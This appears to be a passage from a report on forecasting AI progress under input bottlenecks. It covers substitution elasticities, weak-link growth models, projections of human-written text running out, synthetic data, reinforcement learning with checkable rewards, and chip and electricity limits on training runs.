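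The worked example suggests an answer to Salter. With σ = 0.5 and Z at 100, an invention that makes each unit of X do the work of two raises output from 1.98 to 3.92, while the same improvement in Z raises it only to 1.99. If the two inventions are equally hard to make, a business that cares only about total cost will still pay for the one that saves X. With σ = 2, doubling the usefulness of X raises output from 30.25 to only 32.6, while doubling that of Z raises it to 57.3, so inventors would do better to improve the abundant input and use it in place of the scarce one.

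Daron Acemoglu built this trade-off into a general theory of directed technical change. Scarcity raises an input's price, and so the reward for saving it, while abundance offers inventors a larger market. *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) connects the theory with 1960s work on induced invention. The theory also applies to deliberate efforts to replace an input. According to *The environment and directed technical change*, temporary taxes and subsidies can move innovation from dirty to clean inputs if the two are substitutable enough, but delay makes the eventual transition longer.

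But prices leave much unexplained. Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, pointed out that businesses always want to cut costs, so this motive can't explain why they work on one problem before another. He thought engineers work on whatever visibly holds up the rest of the process. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, Frederick Taylor and his colleagues showed a new steel that could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, when the previous maximum for heavy cuts was about 22. Existing lathes could not withstand the strain. Manufacturers had to redesign the frames, gears and controls before they could use the steel properly, and the new machines could do much more than cut faster.

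Strikes focused attention in the same way. When boilermakers in Manchester went on strike, their employer William Fairbairn developed a riveting machine and patented it in 1837. By his account, two men and a boy could fix as many rivets in an hour with it as three men and a boy had in a twelve-hour day. Skilled riveters had probably been expensive for years, but the strike made their labour unavailable.

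Rosenberg conceded that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and most of his are successes. But he suggested that bottlenecks led to invention more readily in factories than on farms because factory engineers could often solve the problems they noticed, while farmers had to wait for specialists in genetics or soil chemistry. A shortage that AI companies' own engineers run into every day fits the factory pattern better than one that affects hospitals or regulators.

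### Energy in the short run and the long run

The oil shocks of the 1970s provide a better test than anecdotes. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) studied how the American economy responded when fossil fuel became expensive. An earlier 2012 version, *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, sets out the approach in detail and uses annual data from 1949 onwards on output, capital, labour, and the quantity and price of oil, coal and gas. In the production function, X is fossil energy and Z is a bundle of capital and labour. Each has its own technology level, which rises when the economy learns to get more from that input.

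Nobody can observe those technology levels, so the economists had to infer them together with σ. For any assumed σ, the formula and the data imply a history of energy-saving technology, and the estimation favours the σ that gives the smoothest history. Suppose fuel's share of national income doubles in a year while output per unit of fuel hardly changes, roughly as happens in an oil shock. With σ = 0.5, the formula implies that energy-saving technology halved that year. With σ close to 0, it implies almost no change, which is much more plausible.

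The best estimate was 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127, so American businesses could barely replace fuel with capital or labour within a year. But the implied level of energy-saving technology began to rise quickly after the price rises of the 1970s, while progress in technology that saved capital and labour tended to slow. Hassler and colleagues interpret this as research effort shifting from saving capital and labour to saving energy. In their 2019 working paper, they project that spending on fossil energy will rise to a little under 10 percent of income in the long run, compared with 100 percent if invention could not be redirected toward saving energy.

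The long-run figure is much less certain than the short-run one. In 2012 the same economists had estimated a long-run share near one half, or just below 30 percent if an alternative source of energy was available. The cause of the change after 1973 is also uncertain. With σ so close to 0, their measure of energy-saving technology is nearly the same as output per unit of fossil fuel. That ratio rises when somebody invents a better engine, but also when a factory buys an efficient model that was already on sale, a power company builds a nuclear plant, or heavy industry moves abroad.

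Some delay would occur even without invention. *Nonrenewable Resource Allocation under Intertemporally Dependent Demand* attributes the slow response to the price rises of 1973 and 1979 partly to equipment, because users had to modify processes and order and install new machines. The adjustment was nevertheless large. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), also by Hassler and colleagues, shows that oil consumption per person peaked in the 1970s, both in the United States and worldwide. Casey (2017) obtains the same contrast from a different model. In that model, nothing can substitute for energy in the short run, but energy's share of spending is constant in the long run because research responds to prices.

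A value of σ is thus of little use without a stated period. A forecaster who applied a correct 1974 value to 1994 would have greatly overstated the potential damage from expensive oil, while one who used the long-run value for 1975 would have missed a recession. The length of the long run depends on what has to change, since a power station may run for forty years and a company can replace a piece of software in an afternoon.

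### Weak links and physical limits

The argument against relying on substitutes begins with the fact that a job can have many steps, so a machine may do one step very well and still leave the whole job almost as slow as before. Amdahl's law, the earlier formula for splitting a program among several processors, also covers this case. Here p is the share of the working time that speeds up, and n is how many times faster that part gets.

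If people spend 80 percent of their time on a project doing work that AI can do ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even an infinitely fast AI would make it only five times faster. This calculation is the constant-elasticity formula at σ = 0.5, with the speeds of the steps as inputs, so making half of a job ten times faster yields the same 1.82 as in the table.

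Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to the whole economy. In their model, a machine can fully replace a person within a task, but a surplus of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. Charles Jones calls the scarce tasks weak links. The model therefore contains both perfect substitutes and a bottleneck, so we can't draw conclusions about the tasks around the code from finding that AI can replace people at writing code.

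Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks at 0.3 and offer two kinds of evidence. First, studies of how readily businesses replace labour with capital mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and the value for tasks should be lower because those studies include the effect of automating new tasks. Second, the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. As in the top row of the table, the share going to the input that became abundant is shrinking.

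When the model follows the historical pace of automation across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but income becomes infinite only around 2060, after the last weak links are gone. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to this mechanism. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses that Jones still expects AI's capabilities to keep growing very rapidly.

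The conclusion depends on how fast people can move to the weak links. Suppose machines make 17 of 20 equally important tasks free and unlimited. With σ = 0.3, output rises about 2.3 times if only the same people keep doing the other three tasks. It rises about 15 times if everyone from the 17 tasks moves to those three and does them as well as the people already there. Jones and Tonetti's equations allow people to move between tasks, but in practice a typist can't quickly become a surgeon.

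The model also assumes that the list of tasks is fixed and that each task is essential. In practice a business may drop a task, as banks did with much counter service when customers began to use cash machines and websites. The estimate of how many tasks machines have taken over so far comes from asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the framework but puts growth at 30 percent or more by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, because automation may come earlier than Jones assumes.

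Weak links can have the opposite effect in forecasts of harm. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when every link matters, breaking one can do great damage. An AI with superhuman programming skill could help somebody attack the financial system long before AI can run a bank. The forecaster should ask whether the harm requires completing the whole chain or breaking just one link. Some harms require many steps in a row, and then the steps AI can't speed up also slow the attacker, as Amdahl's law predicts.

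Other limits come from physics. Lovins (1973), in *Thermal Limits to World Energy Use*, observed that nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so there is a maximum amount they can safely use on Earth, whatever the technology. Switching to another energy source on Earth doesn't remove this limit if the new source also adds heat. But the limit is a long way off. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, while the Earth absorbs around 120,000 trillion watts from the sun. If energy use grew 3 percent a year, it would take about 140 years to reach 1 percent of the sunlight absorbed.

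A physical limit shows for certain whether another input can replace the scarce one only if someone has worked out how close current practice is to that limit. Some practices are already close. For example, a study of how patients fare five years after treatment takes five years, however quickly a computer analyses the results, unless doctors accept an earlier sign as a substitute.

### A checklist for a claimed bottleneck

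These questions turn the premise that "nothing will replace X" into something a forecaster can check.

1. **What job does the input do?** Describe the job without naming the input. A car needs energy that it can carry, and petrol is one way to supply it. Then check whether the harm in the forecast depends on this job, at what scale, and whether one success would be enough.

2. **What else could do the job?** Include methods that use less of the input and ways to drop the step altogether. For each candidate, note which part of the job it covers, since a partial substitute leaves a weak link.

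3. **What stage has each candidate reached?** Nordhaus's grades will do: in wide use, in pilot plants, in development or speculative. The grade says more about the next ten years than about the next fifty, so a distant forecast should leave room for candidates that nobody has listed.

4. **What does it cost, and how fast is the cost changing?** Compare it with what users would pay if the shortage got worse, as well as with today's price. An option that costs a hundred times too much can be ignored for a two-year forecast, but not for a thirty-year one.

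5. **How long would it take to replace the input at scale?** Add up the time for development, permits, construction and training, allowing for steps that can run in parallel. If the total is longer than the forecast period, the bottleneck may hold even though a perfectly good substitute exists.

6. **What becomes scarce next?** Estimate how far output could rise before another input stops it. Electric cars reduce the need for oil but increase the need for batteries, charging points and electricity, so the forecast needs a figure for each of these, and the first one to run short sets the new limit.

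## Running out of human-written text

Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI forecast that AI developers will run out of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. They estimated how much usable text exists, projected how much developers will want, and looked for the year when demand would reach supply. The forecast is easy to check because they published every step. The first version came out in 2022, and the date range comes from the 2024 revision.

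### Supply and demand

"Will we run out of data?" (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages. At an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, that comes to some 440 trillion tokens. All three figures are uncertain, and a simulation that varied them gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

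Much of that text is poor training material. Filtering experiments suggested that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, with little loss of performance. But they can also train a model on the same text for several passes, or epochs, which Villalobos and colleagues judged could have the same effect as using a dataset three to five times the size. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition multiplies its value by four, 510 trillion raw tokens become about 400 trillion effective ones. In their summary of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

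They projected demand in two ways. The first extrapolates past growth. In a sample of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training datasets grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude (a factor of 2.4) a year. The largest dataset in 2024 held roughly 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, growing to 400 trillion tokens, a rise of 1.6 orders of magnitude, would take 1.6 ÷ 0.38, or about four years.

The other projection starts from compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. By a widely used rule of thumb, a developer gets the best model for a given amount of compute C by using 20 tokens for each parameter, so that N = D/20. Then C = 6D²/20, and

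D = √(20/6 × C).

At 5 × 10^28 FLOP, D is about 400 trillion tokens, which is the whole effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues expected training runs to reach that size in 2028. When they combined the two projections, they also got 2028 as the median year for using up the text, with an 80 percent chance that it would happen between 2026 and 2032.

As with Jevons's coal, a larger stock would hardly change the date. With use growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, twice as much text would last only another 0.8 years. Private messages and closed social media would add about a year and a half, if law and privacy allowed developers to use them. The stock runs out sooner if developers train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, as many do because small models are cheaper to run. With five times the recommended tokens per parameter, it lasts until 2027, and with a hundred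 times, only until 2025.

### The condition that readers dropped

In 2022 the same group expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. It estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of such text, roughly half of them from books, papers and other curated sources. Researchers then found that models can learn better from carefully filtered web pages than from curated text, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. They also found that models can train on the same text for several epochs, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The expected date moved from 2024 to 2028 because methods had improved, while the amount of text on the web had hardly changed.

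Villalobos and colleagues expected more such improvements. They dismissed paying people to write, because 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They had more hope for text written by models, for other kinds of data such as images or genetic sequences, and for methods that learn more from each token. Even with a fixed dataset, developers could keep enlarging the model, which might allow up to two more orders of magnitude of compute before progress levelled off. Their forecast also followed the argument about directed invention, in that they thought companies would spend more on replacing text as it became scarce. "We expect such efforts to succeed", they wrote.

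Retellings of the forecast often left out that expectation. *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck'* (O'Brien, 2024), an Associated Press report that Fortune ran under a headline about possible disaster for Google and Meta, gave the dates without it. The forecasters are partly responsible, since one of them, Tamay Besiroglu, told O'Brien that there was "a serious bottleneck here". *大模型竞争进入下半场* (Yao Yi'an, 2026), a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, repeats the range of 2026 to 2032 and adds that adding parameters and compute no longer brings proportional gains. A research paper, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026), also simplifies the forecast, citing it for the claim that datasets would match the stock "in 2026", the earliest year of the range.

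### Sparse models need more text

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many newer models are sparse, meaning they contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Sparse models perform better for the same compute, but they need more text per active parameter.

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, worked out what this does to the forecast. He started from 40 tokens per parameter, which Meta had measured as the best ratio for its large dense model Llama 3. Experiments with sparse models suggested multiplying by six when one parameter in 32 is active, which gives 240. With 240 in place of 20, the formula becomes

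D = √(240/6 × C).

A model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which Nesov thought possible in 2026, would then need 400 trillion tokens. Under the older rule, a model would need that many only with about twelve times as much compute. A sparse model trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need 1,400 trillion. The largest datasets developers had disclosed held 36 to 40 trillion tokens, so five passes through one would supply at most 200 trillion.

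One reader replied that even five passes might be optimistic, because the experiments on repetition had used datasets of under a trillion tokens. A much larger dataset may already contain the same ideas many times in different words, in which case training on it again would improve a model less.

Nesov concluded that AI that hasn't crossed the crucial thresholds by about 2030 might take decades more to do so, but this rests on three premises together: text runs out, funding for larger training systems stops growing around 2029, and reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that pre-training has already created. Others gave the text shortage less weight. In 2023, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance that insufficient data would stall scaling at 10 percent. Bengio and colleagues list data shortages among the factors that could cause progress to slow or level off by 2030.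 None of them argued from the text shortage alone that the dangers of AI are far off, and a forecaster who does so needs to explain why each possible substitute for human-written text will fail.

### Making the same text go further

Repeating text is the simplest substitute. Up to four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text, and after that the gains shrink quickly, according to the summary of earlier experiments in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). The trouble is overfitting. On the first passes a model learns patterns that also hold in new text, but later it increasingly memorises the exact wording, and its predictions about new text get worse. Baron and colleagues use a formula for prediction error that includes this penalty:

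penalty = P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

R is the number of epochs, or passes through the data, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of distinct tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. With a single pass, R − 1 is zero, so there is no penalty. The penalty grows with more passes, a larger model or a smaller dataset. Under earlier training recipes, the predicted error on a dataset of 100 million tokens therefore starts to rise again once compute exceeds a fairly modest level.

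Better training methods can postpone that point. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with as much compute as they could use. They made weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero to discourage memorising, about 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). They estimate that, with unlimited compute, the standard method, which already repeats text, would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single model one-eighth its size, trained to imitate it, kept 83 percent of the benefit. When they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

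Baron and colleagues then adjusted the training settings as models grew. On 100 million tokens, these adjustments and ensembling together reduced perplexity, a measure of how unsure a model is about the next token, by 14 percent compared with the previous recipe. More compute kept improving the model instead of making it worse.

All these experiments are very small. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) goes up to 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion tokens, and warns that its conclusions may well change for sparse models. A dataset of 40 trillion tokens is 13,000 times larger. Kim and colleagues predict that their saving will persist at larger sizes, but this is itself an extrapolation from a fitted curve.

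If the saving does persist, it can be converted into time. The table does this on the assumption that demand for text keeps growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year.

| Change | Effect | Shift in the date when text runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much text on the web | 2 times the supply | 0.8 years later |
| The training methods of Kim and colleagues | 5.17 times less text needed | 1.9 years later |
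| Sparse models at 240 tokens per parameter | 3.5 times more text needed | 1.4 years earlier |

The better methods and the move to sparse models nearly cancel out. Even a fivefold one-time gain in data efficiency delays the limit by only a couple of years. To remove the limit, data efficiency would have to improve by a factor of about 2.4 every year, as fast as demand grows. Villalobos and colleagues note that the compute efficiency of training methods has been improving at roughly that pace, but nobody knows how much of the improvement comes from needing less text.

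### Text written by models

Models can produce as much text as anyone could want. In early 2024, OpenAI's systems were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day. At that rate, they would write 36.5 trillion words a year, close to the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl, the public archive used to build most open training datasets.

But a model trained on the output of other models can lose the rarer parts of human writing. Suppose one document in 1,000 deals with an obscure subject, and a new model learns from 1,000 documents that an older model wrote. Even if the older model writes about the subject as often as people do, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the 1,000 documents mentions it. The new model then can't learn about the subject, and neither can any later model trained only on the new one's output. Over several generations the output becomes blander and less accurate.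 Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, compared this to photocopying a photocopy when O'Brien interviewed him. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this "model collapse" in several types of model, as The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) recounts.

The example also suggests the remedy, which is to include human text in every round so that rare subjects keep reappearing. Villalobos and colleagues cite several experiments in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the damage. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reports on a newer study that found a gradual loss of performance and a way to contain it. So collapse is mainly a danger for developers who use synthetic text carelessly, although the spread of AI text on the web makes carelessness easier. AI seems to have helped produce over a third of the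 pages added to the web since ChatGPT came out, according to a Pew Research Center estimate from August 2026 cited in The AI Downside.

Avoiding collapse doesn't make synthetic text as useful as new human text. Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter*, an account of the annual AI Index report, says that mixtures of real and synthetic data can speed up pre-training but don't beat good real data. Purely synthetic training works mainly for small or specialised models, and it works best where something other than the model can check the output. AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, could learn entirely from synthetic data because a program could verify each proof.

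People can also do the checking. Yao describes a project by the data company Snorkel AI and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center to identify patients with HER2-positive cancer. Experts wrote eight rules for classifying medical records, a program applied the rules, and the team tested and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model was 93 percent accurate. The project still depended on scarce human knowledge, but needed much less than labelling every record by hand would have.

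### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems and a way to check answers, but no human-written solutions. In the usual method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then compares each attempt with its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

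If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, even though it has the most to learn from them.

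Reinforcement learning may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

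Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 grade-school problems it solved least often, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that the training had made correct answers more likely without adding new ways of reasoning, and had even removed some. They limited this conclusion to the training methods of the time, and also found that distillation from a stronger model does add abilities.

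Even if this result held for every model, it would matter less for forecasts than it seems. A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. If training raises the success rate from 1 to 60 percent, pass@256 only rises from 92 to nearly 100 percent, but someone who asks once is 60 times as likely to get a correct answer, which for most uses is a new capability. The exception is a user who can easily check answers, such as an attacker who runs each piece of code to see whether it breaks into a system, because that user could already get the answer from the base model by trying often enough.

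Later experiments support both sides, depending on the task and the training method. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though longer training modestly improved its reasoning. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) traced the abilities lost in training to problems that the base model rarely solves. If it succeeds 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer, so training seldom reinforces the right method and may displace it. Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on those problems, which improved results for both single and repeated attempts.

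Cai and colleagues tackled the same problems with a little help from a teacher. They found about 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve, trained the model on the teacher's worked solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher contributed to this gain, so the result doesn't show that a model can achieve it through practice alone.

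Tasks with several steps offer better evidence for that. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use a search tool on questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the second search depends on the result of the first. Out of 100 such questions, the trained model could solve five that the base model never solved in 64 attempts, but failed on one that the base model could solve. That difference could easily be chance, and there was no gain on mathematics without tools. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a larger effect from training a model to write specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7 percent of problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3 percent after. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version never did, and failed on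 one that the earlier version had solved.

That result is enough to reject the general claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its starting point. But we can't infer from it how often reinforcement learning does so in the largest systems, because the models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters and their developers spent far less on training than the leading companies do.

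### What practice and longer answers cost

Practice through reinforcement learning also teaches a model little for the compute it uses. Philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pre-training, each token provides up to 16 bits of new information early on and about 3 later. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single right-or-wrong verdict, which provides at most one bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in late pre-training. Ord estimates that the gap ranges from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, with longer tasks at the upper end.

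These are limits on what a model could learn, and Ord admits that some bits are worth more than others. Whether a solution works is worth knowing, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum usually isn't. Still, he thinks the gap affects what kind of progress to expect. Pre-training on all sorts of text improved models in thousands of areas nobody was targeting, whereas he expects reinforcement learning to bring deep gains in the chosen subjects and fewer unexpected gains elsewhere.

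In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used charts published by OpenAI to estimate the returns to additional compute. A hundred times more compute for reinforcement learning raised scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from about 33 to 66 percent. A hundred times more inference compute raised them from about 20 to 80 percent, a gain that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match. Companies could afford such increases in reinforcement learning only because they began from almost nothing. Multiplying its compute by ten adds about 9 percent to the training total if it starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if the two start equal. A chart from the company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached equal amounts by July 2025. In an earlier version of the paper, *How well does RL scale?*,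 Ord (2025) concluded that this "lengthens timelines", given that the growth of pre-training had also stalled.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the evidence for Ord's calculation is thin. OpenAI's original chart had no numbers on its compute axes, and Ord estimated the slopes from a few points. In another, much smaller experiment, a better algorithm more than doubled the return on extra compute. Ord's calculation assumes that nobody will find a better way to do reinforcement learning, much as the 2022 text forecast assumed that nobody would find better ways to use web pages.

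Inference compute is a substitute that needs no further training data. A model that writes more before it answers can try another approach and catch some of its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning made the extra length useful. In one comparison Ord cites, the trained model could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. But the customer pays for those tokens with every question, while the cost of training is spread over all users.

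That expense falls quickly for any fixed level of performance. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December a newer model needed about 5 million. After allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell threefold in eight months, and it estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. Developers can also use long answers to train smaller models, a process called distillation.

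### The position in late 2026

AI capabilities have kept improving since the revised text forecast appeared in June 2024. METR's time horizon for the best models rose from around 50 minutes in early 2025 to about one working week in November 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025. Anyone who expected progress to slow on the date the 2022 forecast gave for running out of high-quality text would have been wrong.

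The shortage may not have fully arrived, so it is too early to conclude that the substitutes have overcome it. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 calculations. By the rule for dense models, a run of that size would ideally use about 58 trillion tokens. Nesov's rule for sparse models gives 200 trillion, the amount that five passes through the largest disclosed datasets would supply. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about two and a half years, in 2029. The dates that Villalobos and colleagues gave could therefore still turn out to be right.

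Pre-training has probably started growing again. When Ord called it stalled, OpenAI had recently withdrawn GPT-4.5, its largest model until then, for which Nesov estimates about 3 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to August 2026, shows that the compute used for the largest training runs is still growing exponentially. These totals include reinforcement learning, but it would have had to take about 70 percent of GPT-6 Astra's compute for that model's pre-training to have been no larger than GPT-4.5's. That is possible, but OpenAI would then have moved well beyond the equal split at which Ord expected further growth to become very expensive.

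Companies are also still paying for human writing, which they would have little reason to do if models could replace it. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese business report from July 2026, describes AI companies buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, with booksellers' sales up fivefold in a few months. The shortage is worse in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content (Stan 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

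Progress seems slower where answers are hard to check. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in their November tests, even as scores on checkable tasks kept rising. Bengio and colleagues add that leading systems still had trouble counting objects in an image and recovering from simple errors in long pieces of work. Ord's argument predicts this pattern, but we would expect it anyway because some tasks are harder than others. Nobody can measure the lag well, because the same tasks are hard to score. Each new way of checking answers also brings another kind of work within reach, and Epoch AI says that much of the recent effort in reinforcement learning has gone into fields beyond mathematics and programming.

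Substitutes seem to have replaced human-written text for only some of its uses in training. Where a program can check the answers, models no longer need people to write out solutions, so that part of the constraint is largely gone. In general pre-training, repeating text and using better methods have delayed the shortage by perhaps a few years. Models still depend mostly on human writing for broad knowledge, rare subjects, less common languages and expert judgement. A risk forecast should therefore start from the skill that the harm requires. A shortage of text offers little protection against AI that finds flaws in software, because a computer can confirm each success, but for now it offers more where success depends on judgement that nobody has learned to check automatically.

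## Chips, memory and electricity

Even with enough text, developers need chips to train models and electricity to run the chips. In 2024, Epoch AI published a forecast that compared these limits. Epoch AI assumed that developers would keep increasing training compute fourfold a year, so the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. It then estimated how large a run each input would allow.

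| Limit | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million, counted as H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Text, images and video | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | not a supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

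A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. Latency is the delay while chips pass results to one another. Training handles batches of text one after another, and each batch has to go through every layer of the network in turn. A large enough model would therefore take longer than nine months to train, however many chips the developer owned. Using bigger batches shortens training, but only up to a point.

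The lowest of these limits determines how large a training run can be. Epoch concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was probably feasible, and that electricity would be the first limit reached, followed by chips. That order is uncertain because the ranges overlap so much. If chip production were near the bottom of its range and electricity in the middle, chips would be the limit.

### How 5,000 times the compute becomes 6 gigawatts

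Epoch started its electricity estimate from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. If power rose in proportion, that run would need 135 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the average output of all American power stations in 2023.

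Epoch expected three changes to bring that down. Chips would do four times as many operations per watt, calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would double that again, and runs would last three times as long. Together they give a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, so

power = 5,000 ÷ 24 × 27 megawatts ≈ 5.6 gigawatts,

which Epoch rounds to 6.

All three changes reduce the generating capacity that a training run needs, but in different ways. Better chips and shorter numbers reduce the electricity used per operation. A longer run uses the same total electricity but spreads it over about 216 days instead of 72, so the developer needs a smaller connection to the grid.

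The ways to limit power demand also differ in whether developers can repeat them. Chips' energy efficiency had improved by a factor of about 1.28 a year since 2010 and may continue to. Developers can shrink numbers from 8 bits to 4, but few halvings are left. Epoch doubted that training runs would ever last more than a year, because better chips and methods would overtake a model before its training ended. In this calculation, the power needed for the largest run grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year up to 2030. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year after that and only chip efficiency keeps improving, the power needed grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.28, or about 3.1, a year. The electricity limit would then tighten faster in the 2030s even without setbacks.

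The result is sensitive to its inputs. The largest run needs 17 gigawatts if runs stay at 72 days, or about 18 gigawatts if compute grows fivefold a year instead of fourfold.

Epoch expected American data centres to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If one company held a third of that and put 80 percent of its share into a single training run, the run would have 8 gigawatts, a little more than it needed, though the capacity would be spread over several states.

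Spreading a training run over distant sites is a good substitute for using one enormous site, because the sites have to exchange results only once per batch. Each exchange takes at least 110 milliseconds around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, which leaves time for about 240 million batches in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per batch, developers could train with 6 × 10^31 FLOP, far more than the power supply would allow. They would need much more cable capacity between sites, but that costs little compared with the chips.

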